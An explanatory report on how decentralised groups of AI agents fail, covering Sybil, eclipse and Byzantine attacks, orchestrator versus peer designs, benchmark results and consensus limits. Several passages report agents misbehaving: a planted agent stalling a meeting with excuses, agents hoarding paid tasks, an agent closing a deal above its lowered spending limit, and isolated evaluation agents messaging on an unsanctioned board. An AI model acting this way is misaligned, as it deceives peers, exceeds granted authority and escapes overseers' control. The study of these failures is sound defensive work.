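# Failure modes of decentralised coordination among AI agents

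## Agents, identities and links in a group with no central authority

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It plans a step towards a task, acts, observes the result and continues. Software around the model, called a harness, turns the model's text into actions such as running a program or sending a message, and returns the results to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, uses the loop to distinguish agents from systems that answer one prompt and stop. The loop lets the operator, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent runs, state a goal and leave the steps to the agent.

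Agents coordinate when each one fits its actions to what the others do, because the result depends on all of them. For example, two programming agents have to avoid both fixing the same fault, and four scheduling agents have to book the same hour in four calendars. Agents coordinate over links. A link is any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a direct message, a call to another program, or a file that both can read and change.

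In a group with no central authority, agents deal with one another peer-to-peer and none has authority over the rest. They rely on a protocol, meaning the rules that participants expect one another to follow when they exchange messages, work or payments. Many other deployments do have a central authority, such as an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to a company's other agents and collects their results. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic society" for agents that coordinate on their own for different operators. It argues that such a society would be useful because people read slowly and can keep up only so many working relationships, so any task that passes through several people has to wait for all of them. In the paper's example, a professor's agent asks a student's agent a question directly, and the professor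 and student hear about it at the end.

### Ten agents and a task board

Suppose ten small firms rely on the same open-source accounting program, and each firm assigns one agent to help maintain it. No firm can inspect or switch off another firm's agent. The agents share a task board that lists faults to repair, some with a fee attached. There is no central server, so each agent keeps its own copy of the board and passes new entries to the three agents it is linked to, for a total of fifteen links. Anyone may add a name to the board.

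Under the protocol, an agent claims a task by posting its name beside it. When the agent finishes, two other agents check the repair and rate it from one to five. Tasks with a fee go first to names with high ratings. A repair enters the program when more than half of the names on the board vote for it, so a board with ten names requires six votes.

Counting votes makes sense only if each name stands for a separate participant. In a group of ten, an operator that adds nine names to its own holds ten of the nineteen votes and wins every majority vote alone. It can also give its own work many top ratings. This is a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many participants to gain influence that depends on their number.

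The group also depends on each agent doing its share. Checking a repair costs the checker's firm money in model use, while a sound program benefits all ten firms. An agent that claims the paid tasks and never checks anyone's work therefore does better than the others, as long as they keep checking. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared effort while contributing less than the arrangement expects. An agent can free-ride without using false names or making false statements.

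Agent 4 learns about tasks, ratings and votes only through its links to three neighbours. An attacker that controls all three can hide a task from agent 4 or report a vote that never took place, and agent 4 has no other source to check them against. Security researchers call this an eclipse attack. False names make it easier, because an operator with nine of them has nine candidates for the three places around agent 4.

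### How a participant departs from the protocol

Now a task with a large fee reaches agent 7, one of agent 4's neighbours. The protocol requires agent 7 to pass the entry on, but agent 4 sees only that no message arrives. This could have at least four causes.

Agent 7 may have crashed, perhaps because its firm's credit with the model provider ran out. A crashed participant stops and sends no more messages, but its earlier messages are as reliable as they were before the crash.

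It may have made an honest error, meaning that it is running and trying to follow the protocol but has wrongly concluded that agent 4 already has the entry. Language models make errors like this often enough that peers have to plan for them, and peers can also make them worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the Gradient Institute study, describes a case from a public experiment in which several agents, none of them hostile, shared a file system. One agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted, and the whole group turned to recovering it, although people repeatedly told them that there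 had never been a list.

A participant with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including telling different peers different things. Agent 7 might withhold the task from agent 4, tell agent 5 that somebody has already finished it, and tell agent 6 that the fee has doubled. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan. They can communicate only by messenger, and traitors among them try to confuse the rest. The generals represent computer components, some of which may give conflicting information to different parts of a system. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it covers both corrupted memory and deliberate sabotage. A designer who wants a system to withstand Byzantine faults therefore can't assume anything about what the faulty participants will do.

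Finally, agent 7 may be working correctly and may have kept the task to itself because having fewer rivals improves its chance of the fee. This is rational deviation, in which a participant breaks a protocol because doing so serves its own objective. *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes* (Shneidman and Parkes) considers a node, a computer that takes part in a network, whose software has been proved to follow the specification correctly. It asks, "Given a choice, would a node choose to follow it?" *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues) argues that a service spanning several organisations has to tolerate both Byzantine nodes, which depart from the specification arbitrarily, and selfish nodes, which depart from it to increase their own benefit.

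These types of failure need different remedies. After a crash, agent 4 can still get its information through a spare link. A second agent that checks the board will catch many honest errors, though the phantom contact list shows how checkers can repeat an error themselves. A small payment for each entry passed on could remove agent 7's reason to hoard tasks, but it would not stop a saboteur.

With AI agents it is often hard to tell which remedy applies. Chugh and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody can distinguish strategic deception from honest communication, for instance when a statement can't be checked until later. They classify incompetent, temporarily unavailable, misconfigured, compromised and malicious agents all as "faulty". This grouping is sensible for the recipient of a message, who has to cope with it whatever the cause, but it is less useful to someone designing fees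 or penalties, which work only on participants that respond to them.

All four definitions also require a protocol precise enough to break, but agents often work from instructions in ordinary language, which leave gaps. In one experiment, Chugh and colleagues had a professor's agent arrange a staff meeting with the agents of several teaching assistants, and replaced one honest agent with one whose aim was to stall. It always replied promptly, each time with an excuse for why its operator could not attend. The task did not specify how many people had to be available or who could postpone the meeting. The professor's agent often let the meeting slip past the requested week, in some runs by cancelling a booking it had already made. The stalling agent was plainly working against the group, but it is hard to name a rule it broke.

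### Failures sorted by what the agents are after

A group can fail even when every agent behaves honestly and competently, so a list of individual agents' faults is incomplete. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) instead sorts failures by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same outcome. Conflict is failure among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. The paper defines conflict broadly, as any outcome where some agent could have done better without leaving any other agent worse off. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as when sellers' agents work together to keep prices high.

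The researchers also ran their own test of miscoordination, in which two language models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. The models failed in 2 of 40 simulations when they had not been trained on any country's rules. They failed in 31 of 40 after the researchers trained one on the American convention of yielding to the right and the other on an Indian convention of yielding to the left, because the two rules were incompatible even though each was workable on its own.

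Free-riding belongs under conflict, since the free-rider gains by making the group worse off. Sybil and eclipse attacks are harder to classify. The attacker and victim have different objectives, but the attack exploits a weakness in how the group counts identities or passes messages. Hammond and colleagues treat such weaknesses separately, as risk factors that can lead to any of the types of failure they describe.

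They also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, while conflict and collusion may get worse. The driving test used GPT-3.5, an old model, so it cannot settle the matter. Results from the newer scheduling experiments are mixed. In one arrangement, with a professor's agent on Claude Opus 4.8 and assistants' agents on GPT-5.4, Chugh and colleagues found that honest agents failed to agree on a group meeting in all ten runs, whether there were three, five or seven assistants. The harness held each conversation in a separate context, so the professor's agent could not combine the replies. When the researchers gave each agent a single context for all its conversations, the same models succeeded in nine of ten runs with seven assistants. Better models may well help, but the obstacle here was the separate contexts, and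 ten runs are enough to show a difference that large.

### Who can act when something goes wrong

Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three settings according to the least amount of common governance that binds any two agents that interact.

| Setting | Who makes the rules | What trust rests on | Who can act on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which deploys every agent | Knowing where each agent came from | That organisation, on all the agents |
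| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a mediator such as a marketplace | A framework that covers all participants | Each organisation on its own agents; the framework on what passes between them |
| Open environment | Nobody for the whole; some participants adopt voluntary standards | What an agent can verify for itself, if anything | Each organisation on its own agents; beyond that, only collective effort |

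If one firm ran all ten maintenance agents, it could list them, read their logs and quickly stop agent 7. It would also notice a false name, because it assigns the names. Much can still go wrong under singular governance, including honest errors spreading between agents, but somebody has the authority to step in.

Under federated governance the ten firms would sign an agreement and use a common register of agents. Each firm could correct only its own agent and would rely on the agreement to correct the others. Reid and colleagues illustrate this constraint with a buyer that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. A few days into the negotiation, the buyer realises the figure should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer cannot undo the sale because someone else controls the other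 side of the deal, so it has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

The group as first described is an open environment, since anyone may add a name, no party enforces the protocol, and there is no process for resolving disputes. A firm can restrict what its own agent can do and have it treat every incoming message as possibly hostile. Or it can have its agent deal only with peers that can prove they follow the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement polycentric governance and judge the registers and reputation systems it would need to be largely immature.

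Where an organisation deploys an agent determines which of these settings it enters. The same agent can work under singular governance and later interact with unfamiliar agents on the open internet. Coordination is fully decentralised when no single party can reach every agent, as in open environments and federations without a strong mediator.

### Where such groups exist in 2026

Reid and colleagues report, from consultations with a selection of firms in mid-2026, that organisations run many agents but still rarely connect them by design. Coding products do start several worker agents in parallel, usually under an orchestrator and always for one operator. Agents run by different operators tend to interact through something they share, such as a calendar, document or codebase.

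Open-source software is the clearest case. Contributors to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, use coding agents to write much of its code. These agents work in parallel on one codebase under a common licence, and human maintainers review their work. Commerce has moved less far towards agents dealing with each other. On Amazon's marketplace, large retailers run automated pricing systems that respond to one another's live prices many times a day. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but so far people negotiate for the suppliers. Payment firms are preparing for agents to handle more commerce. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them.

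Agents also have a social network, Moltbook. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could establish only about 17,000 human operators behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. The ratio alone does not prove an attack, since a person may have good reasons to run 88 agents. But the number of accounts backing a claim on Moltbook is very weak evidence of how many people support it.

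On a smaller scale, Sage has kept a group of agents running for over a year in its AI Village project, with persistent memory and access to real services. When asked to interact with agents outside the project, they set up a public code repository as a point of contact, signed up to directories of agents, and revised their conventions when exchanges went badly. Larger groups have formed at laboratories that had not planned them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board at the time of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

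## Central, hierarchical and peer-to-peer coordination

Groups of agents differ in which members exchange messages and in who decides what each member does. Both choices affect how easily a mistake goes uncaught and how much the group loses when one agent stops working.

### Five ways to arrange a group

Suppose 45 agents have to translate a 900-page technical manual. The pages are easy to divide, but the agents' choices depend on one another because the whole manual has to use the same word for the same component.

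Independent agents exchange no messages. The operator gives each one 20 pages in advance, and a program joins the results. If an agent stops, its 20 pages are missing but the other 880 are unaffected. No agent sees another's work, so two of them can use different words for the same valve without noticing. For questions with a short answer, the operator can add a check by giving every agent the same question and taking the most common answer.

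In a centralised group, one orchestrator directs the rest. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing faults in agent systems, describes an orchestrator that splits the request into subtasks, assigns them to workers, monitors progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. For the manual, the orchestrator would also keep the list of agreed terms and return pages that depart from it. It can reassign a worker's pages if that worker stops, but if the orchestrator itself stops, the 44 workers have nobody to report to.

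A hierarchy adds layers. One agent at the top could direct four leads with ten workers each, which again makes 45 agents. The top agent divides the manual into four parts, the leads divide their parts into pages, and each lead checks its own workers before reporting upwards. If a lead stops, its ten workers lose their link to the top agent, which may struggle to replace the lead because it has seen only summaries of their work. Layers allow a group to be larger than one orchestrator could follow. *SPD-RAG* (2026), a paper on answering questions from many documents, cites MegaAgent, a system that ran up to 590 agents by dividing tasks over several levels.

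In a peer-to-peer group, the agents divide the work among themselves. If they are translating a document, for example, they claim pages, argue about terms and read one another's drafts. Any agent can check any other's work, and when one stops, the rest can still reach each other. However, one of them has to notice the pages it left unfinished, and two agents may both decide to translate them.

Agents can also coordinate indirectly, through a board or repository that all of them read and change. An agent marks a page as taken or adds a term to a common glossary, and later agents act on these entries without needing to know who else is in the group. Whoever reads an entry next has to check it, unless the repository requires a review before it accepts a change. An agent that stops may leave a page marked as taken that nobody is translating. If the board runs on a single server, the agents lose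 all contact when that server fails, so the board is a hub even though it isn't used to direct them. The ten firms with the accounting program avoided this by having each agent keep its own copy.

Peer-to-peer coordination can require many more links than an orchestrator or a hierarchy. With either of the latter, 45 agents need 44 links, because every agent except the top one has exactly one link upwards. If every pair of peers is linked, n agents need n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 990 for 45 agents. Doubling the group to 90 raises the orchestrator's links to 89 and the peers' to 4,005. Peers can use fewer links, as the ten maintenance agents did with 15 instead of 45, but then messages have to pass through intermediaries and each agent depends on a few neighbours.

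Each link also adds to what agents have to read. If every agent writes a 1,000-word report per round, an orchestrator with 44 workers has to read 44,000 words, which makes it a bottleneck. In the hierarchy, each lead reads 10,000 words and the top agent reads 4,000, but the top agent learns only what the leads chose to pass on. If all pairs of peers exchange reports, each of the 45 agents has to read as much as the orchestrator did, for a total of nearly two million words.

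### The same tasks under different arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a controlled comparison of five designs: a single agent, independent agents, an orchestrator with workers, peers that could all message one another, and a hybrid in which workers under an orchestrator could exchange some messages directly. They tested 260 combinations of these designs with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks.

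The researchers gave every arrangement the same instructions and tools, and matched total budgets at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial (a token is a word or part of a word). The members of a group therefore had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone. The table gives the average percentage of tasks that each arrangement solved on five of the six sets.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
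|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

In the sixth set, tasks on a computer's command line, independent agents solved 35%, a single agent 34%, and groups with an orchestrator 28%. Across all results, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results included gains of 81% and losses of 70%.

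The run records show why the results for financial analysis and planning differed so much. A single agent doing financial analysis searched the news and then company filings, but used up its budget before covering either in depth. Under an orchestrator, separate agents covered regulatory news, filings and the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. The orchestrator gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although the lookup took no time and every agent could see the inventory. Only one agent was needed, and the messages used up budget it could have spent on planning.

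Two features of the design limit what the table can prove. The program that collected the independent agents' answers joined them together without comparing them or taking a vote, so that column shows parallel work with no checking. A competent operator would add some. The software and command-line sets used only 20 tasks per combination, so the differences of one to three points on software repair mean little.

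Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This rule fitted 94% of 16 cases on the software and command-line sets, but its statistical support is weaker than they suggest. One term in their regression tests whether adding agents helps less where a single agent already does well. It was significant in the simplest analysis, but not after they allowed for all the data coming from six sets of tasks. The effect of single-agent success itself remained significant, but it mostly reflects how hard the tasks are. The office-work results also go against the rule, since agents working as peers improved slightly on a single agent that already solved 63% of the tasks.

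### What the error figures measure

The paper also estimates how far each arrangement amplifies errors. It uses the tokens in the records of each run to estimate how much extra work failures between agents caused. The factor is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 with an orchestrator. These factors do not compare the number of failed tasks, since a single agent already failed about half of the tasks and independent agents could not have failed 17 times as many.

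When Kim and colleagues count failed tasks, the factor is far smaller, at about 1.1 to 1.3. A group with a factor of 1.2 fails 60 tasks in 100 where a single agent fails 50. The larger factors also did little to predict success once the regression controlled for other measures. *SPD-RAG* cites the contrast between 17.2 and 4.4, from an earlier version of the study, as a direct reason for putting a coordinator over its agents, but the counts of failed tasks give much weaker support for that choice.

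A breakdown by type of error is more informative about checking. The rate at which agents failed to use something they had already established was 16 to 25% for single agents and 24% for independent ones, compared with 8% with an orchestrator and 11% among peers. Peers did nearly as well as an orchestrator, so much of the benefit seems to come from having another agent check the work, whether or not it is an orchestrator. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, had a rate of 2% with an orchestrator, 3% among peers and 12% in the hybrid, which had both kinds of link to manage.

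### More agents or more computing

Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the group, up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups of peers peaked at a smaller size, and groups with an orchestrator gained little beyond five agents. Across arrangements, the number of turns, each a round of reasoning and response, followed T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. For ten agents this predicts about 157 turns, compared with an average of 7 for a single agent.

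The researchers infer from this a "hard resource ceiling" at three or four agents, beyond which each has too little budget to reason well. The ceiling holds for a fixed budget, and 4,800 tokens is a very small one. An operator who can use millions of tokens has no reason to expect the same limit. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the efficient size for building applications higher, at about eight agents, where token use per agent was lowest. Total use kept rising as the group grew, however, and low token use per agent doesn't show that eight agents build the best application.

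Later evidence supports the view that much of a group's apparent benefit comes from the extra computing. *PACE* (2026) pooled 516 multi-agent configurations from earlier studies and sorted them by how fair the comparison was. In 96 configurations with equal budgets of reasoning tokens, groups scored 0.7 percentage points below single agents on average. In another 18, which matched the number of steps, groups with an orchestrator scored 4.2 points lower. Those 18 probably come from the same runs as Kim and colleagues' study, because they cover the same software and command-line tasks, again with 20 tasks each, and show almost the same loss. If so, they add no independent confirmation.

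*PACE* compares debate among agents with a vote over independent attempts, a comparison that Kim and colleagues left out. Across 14 configurations, the majority answer from five separate attempts averaged 74.7% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for five agents that debated for two rounds and 67.0% for a single attempt. The result doesn't carry over directly to the manual or to a large program, where the parts have to fit together and there is no single answer to vote on.

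Newer work has also found no arrangement that is best across tasks. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) gradually varied how much an orchestrator left for other agents to decide. This had a modest effect on how the group organised itself, while the type of task and the information agents retained mattered more.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gave agents far larger budgets. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. All received the same instructions, and each had its own virtual machine. The agents divided the work among themselves, with a shared forum for coordination, and were asked to review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent served as a central final check, deciding which findings were valid and new.

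The coordinating group of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents running the same model, each assigned to a particular section of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The group found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, compared with about 3.2 for the independent agents.

Anthropic had confined the independent agents to core directories, but about half of the group's findings lay outside them. Without those findings, the group's rate falls to roughly 4.9 findings per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on that basis.

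Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. An operator who wants to find as many flaws as possible has good reason to use both methods.

Anthropic reports that agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and it expects such cooperation to win out over uncoordinated search. That may well happen, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of talking from that of choosing where to look. That would have required a third group with the same freedom and budget but no forum.

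Individual mistakes also mattered less in this task, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work, whereas programmers building one product depend on each other's code.

### Building a game together

In the second experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which enter the main version of the program only when somebody merges them. The share of merged requests therefore indicates how well the agents' contributions fitted together.

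That share fell as groups grew, most steeply for the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and closed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

Newer models merged most of their requests, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so largely by avoiding files that other agents had written. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, which is the average proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote. Each file is weighted by the proportion the agent wrote itself. An agent that works only on files without other agents' code scores zero. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8)/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.23.

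Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly worked on files that no other agent edited. They isolated themselves, though nobody had cut them off from their peers. This avoids conflicts, and it looks like success when measured by the number of merged requests. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had both a high share of merged requests and a relatively high degree of code sharing.

Anthropic also tried three versions of the instructions. It told agents to form teams, specified which teams to form, or named one agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice made little difference. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace no human player could follow, so it is hard to tell whether a better arrangement would have helped.

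It is also unclear how much of a hierarchy the CEO instruction created, because telling agents to obey a CEO is weaker than building the CEO's authority into the software that runs them. Instructions alone can still make a difference. In an earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) rewrote the role instructions in ChatDev, a system of agents that play roles in a software company, to give the CEO agent the final say. Task success rose by 9.4 percentage points. The tasks and models differed from Anthropic's, so the two results don't contradict each other.

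### Failures that need no bad actor

The ChatDev change came out of a wider study of why groups of agents fail without being attacked. Cemri and colleagues examined 1,642 records of runs from several popular multi-agent systems and derived a taxonomy of 14 types of failure, called MAST. System design faults, such as agents disregarding the task description, repeating finished steps or losing the conversation history, accounted for 44.2% of failures. Another 32.3% arose between agents, for example when one ignored another's input or failed to ask about an unclear request. The remaining 23.5% were failures to check the result properly.

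Adding a reviewer would most directly address the last category, which is the smallest. Even in that category, a later stage can pass work along without properly checking it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared arrangements of agents on forecasting questions, giving each arrangement the same information. In one case, agents working in sequence produced a confident forecast because none of the later agents checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, agents that criticised each other's forecasts talked a minority out of the correct answer. These individual cases show that both failures happen, but not how often.

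MAST describes systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three MAST failures, including the loss of a shared conversation history, don't arise there because each agent keeps its own history. Other failures occur instead, such as an agent never discovering that another has a needed ability. MAST's percentages are therefore a poor guide to an open group like the ten firms' agents.

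The closest test for groups of peers is *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that places agents in a network where each can message only its immediate neighbours. After a fixed number of rounds, every agent gives an answer, and together the answers must solve a joint problem. In one problem, exactly one agent must declare itself leader. In another, each agent must choose a role that none of its neighbours has chosen. All the agents are honest and want the same result.

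The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of problems in networks of 4 to 16 agents. Most models could get all agents to agree on either 0 or 1. They had more trouble choosing a minimal set of coordinators so that every link had a coordinator on at least one end, which requires agents to know what others are choosing without all making the same choice. When the network grew to 100 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell to nearly zero on every problem.

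Part of that fall comes from the scoring, because the whole group fails if one agent is wrong. If each agent independently has a 95% chance of answering correctly, a group of four succeeds 81% of the time and a group of a hundred succeeds 0.6% of the time. The fall therefore doesn't show that individual agents got much worse. The strict score is still the right one for problems where every part must fit. Newer models would probably do better, but they would need to be extremely reliable to keep a hundred peers consistent.

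In the transcripts, groups commonly failed in two ways. Some agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out in the remaining rounds. In others, an agent assumed a strategy at the start and followed it without telling its neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network. However, they sometimes noticed a conflict between two other agents, and direct exchange let them help resolve it.

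### What a hub is worth

An orchestrator would prevent some of these failures. It can announce one strategy at the start, keep one list of who is doing what, and compare results before anyone acts on them. When something goes wrong, investigators can look in one place, the orchestrator's records, and the orchestrator can reassign or stop the agent responsible. Accountability is probably the stronger argument for using one, because Kim and colleagues found that peers catch errors almost as well as an orchestrator does.

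A group with an orchestrator, however, depends on one agent. Suppose each of 45 agents has a 1% chance of stopping on a given day, independently of the others. An orchestrated group then loses its orchestrator on one day in a hundred. In a group of peers, at least one agent stops on about 36 days in a hundred, but the others can carry on. If the orchestrated group had a standby orchestrator with an up-to-date copy of the records, it would lose both on one day in 10,000. That figure holds only if the failures are independent, and two copies of the same model may well fail on the same input.

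A working orchestrator can also fail because it cannot combine the information it receives. In Chugh and colleagues' scheduling experiments, the professor's agent was a hub, and it failed while its harness kept each conversation separate. No worker could compensate, because only the hub communicated with all the others.

Deference is harder to measure, but workers generally act on what the orchestrator tells them, so its wrong assumptions can reach all 44 at once. Among peers in a sparse network, the same mistake has to spread from neighbour to neighbour, and one of them may question it on the way. Yet the orchestrator's own ability seems to matter less than this might suggest. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that groups with strong workers under a weak orchestrator beat groups with weak workers under a strong one. They tried only a few such mixtures, on one set of tasks.

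A hub with a standby is a reasonable default for an operator that runs all its agents, when the work divides cleanly and the results need checking. A single agent is usually better than any group for short tasks whose steps must follow in order.

The ten firms have less choice because no firm has authority over the others' agents. Their agents could elect a leader, and AgentsNet suggests that they would succeed, since six of the ten models tested chose exactly one leader in at least 86% of small networks. The leader could then assign repairs and collect the ratings, but it couldn't read another firm's logs or switch off agent 7. It would also belong to one of the ten firms, which would gain if the best-paid tasks went to its own agent.

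## Agreement when some agents are wrong or dishonest

The ten maintenance agents have no leader they can all trust, so they settle questions by vote. This works only if every agent counts the same votes. Agent 7 could tell agent 4 that it approves a repair but tell agent 5 the opposite. If the other votes are close, agent 4 will add the repair to its copy of the program and agent 5 will not, although both followed the rules. A trusted referee could prevent this by collecting the votes and announcing one result. Without a referee, the agents have to work out from each other's messages how agent 7 voted.

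### Why three agents cannot tolerate one liar

Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to a single sender. Suppose agent 7 tells the others whether a repair passed its tests. All honest receivers must act on the same report, and if agent 7 is honest, that must be the report it sent. If the agents can meet both conditions for one sender, they can repeat the procedure for every agent's vote, and all honest agents will then have the same list of votes to count.

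Suppose only agents 4, 5 and 7 take part, and messages are unsigned, so any agent can misquote another. Agent 7 is honest and sends "passed" to the other two. Agent 5 lies to agent 4, saying agent 7 sent "failed". Agent 4 has to act on "passed", because that is what an honest sender told it.

Now suppose agent 7 is the liar. It sends "passed" to agent 4 and "failed" to agent 5, and agent 5 truthfully tells agent 4 that it heard "failed". Agent 4 has received the same messages as before, so it must again act on "passed". By the same reasoning, agent 5 must act on the "failed" it heard directly from agent 7. The two honest agents therefore act on different reports. Exchanging more messages does not help, because a liar that keeps its story consistent still makes the two cases look alike.

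Adding an honest agent 6 solves the problem. Each receiver tells the other two what it heard from agent 7, then follows the majority of the three versions it holds. If agent 7 lies by sending "passed" to agents 4 and 5 and "failed" to agent 6, and all three receivers are honest, each holds two "passed" and one "failed", so they all act on "passed". If agent 7 is honest and one receiver lies, each honest receiver still holds at least two correct versions out of three.

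A group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f Byzantine faults when messages are unsigned. Four agents can tolerate one liar, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three. Six agents are too few to tolerate two liars. If a procedure let them do so, three agents could run it by each simulating two of the six. One liar among the three would control only two simulated agents, which the procedure can tolerate, so the three could tolerate one liar. Three agents cannot tolerate one liar, so no such procedure exists. Lamport and colleagues showed that settling for approximate agreement does not lower the bound.

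Tolerating more liars also takes many more messages, because agents have to relay one another's reports. In the original procedure, four agents need 9 messages to agree on one sender's report despite one liar, while ten agents need 3,609 to agree despite three. Later procedures need far fewer messages.

Even when the procedure works, it guarantees only that all honest agents have the same count. Three liars among the ten agents can still vote. If three honest agents vote for a harmful repair and four vote against it, the liars can give it the six votes it needs to pass.

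### Signatures, missing links and slow replies

Digital signatures make it harder for an agent to tell others different things without being caught. If agent 7 signs "passed" for agent 4 and "failed" for agent 5, the two can compare the signed messages and see that agent 7 contradicted itself. They then use a default they agreed on in advance. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unforgeable signatures, honest agents can reach agreement no matter how many liars there are. But a signature shows only which name a message was sent under, not whether the message is true or whether two names belong to different operators.

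The 3f + 1 bound also assumes that every agent can message every other agent directly. When links are missing, honest agents may have to relay messages through liars, who can alter them. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates an earlier result for this case. The number of liars must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut the network in two. Each maintenance agent is linked to only three others, and removing those three would cut it off, so the connectivity is at most three. With unsigned messages, the group can therefore tolerate at most one liar, compared with three if every pair of agents were linked.

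All of these results assume that an agent can tell when a message is missing. Agents can't do this if there is no limit on how long a message or a step may take. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that, under these conditions, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group will reach a decision if even one participant might silently stop. This holds even if nobody lies and every message eventually arrives intact.

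The agents cannot tell whether a silent participant has crashed or is only slow. Suppose nine of the maintenance agents have voted on a repair, five for and four against, and agent 7, whose vote will decide the result, has not replied. If the others wait and agent 7 has crashed, they wait forever. If some give up and reject the repair while others receive a late vote in favour, their copies of the program no longer match. Fischer and colleagues proved that every procedure can reach a situation like this. From certain starting positions, the result depends on the order in which messages arrive, and an unlucky series of delays can always leave it undecided for one more step.

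A group can get around the theorem by setting a time limit and treating silence as an abstention, provided that messages arrive within the limit. It can also use a procedure with random choices, which can reduce the chance of never deciding to zero. Time limits are hard to set for AI agents, because one step may take a few seconds or, if the agent runs a long test, several hours. A short limit excludes honest agents that are still working, and a long one lets a single crashed agent delay every vote.

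### Agents that cannot settle on a number

These theorems concern what the best possible procedure can do. Language-model agents often have no such procedure, only an instruction to reach agreement. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested how well such agents reach it. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, it proposed a number to all the others, gave a short justification, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if all the honest ones held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

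In 600 runs with no attacker, the agents succeeded 41.6% of the time. Groups running the model Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and groups running the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Failed runs usually ran out of time. The agents had all the information they needed but lacked a common rule for using it. A very short program could have won every game by having each agent adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round.

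Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four attackers to groups of eight honest agents. The attackers were weaker than Byzantine ones, since they had to send everyone the same message and could not block messages or use false names. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate by keeping the group from finishing, though it almost never got the group to stop on a bad result. The researchers ran each setting only 25 times, with one attack strategy and two fairly small models, so the size of the effect for stronger models is uncertain.

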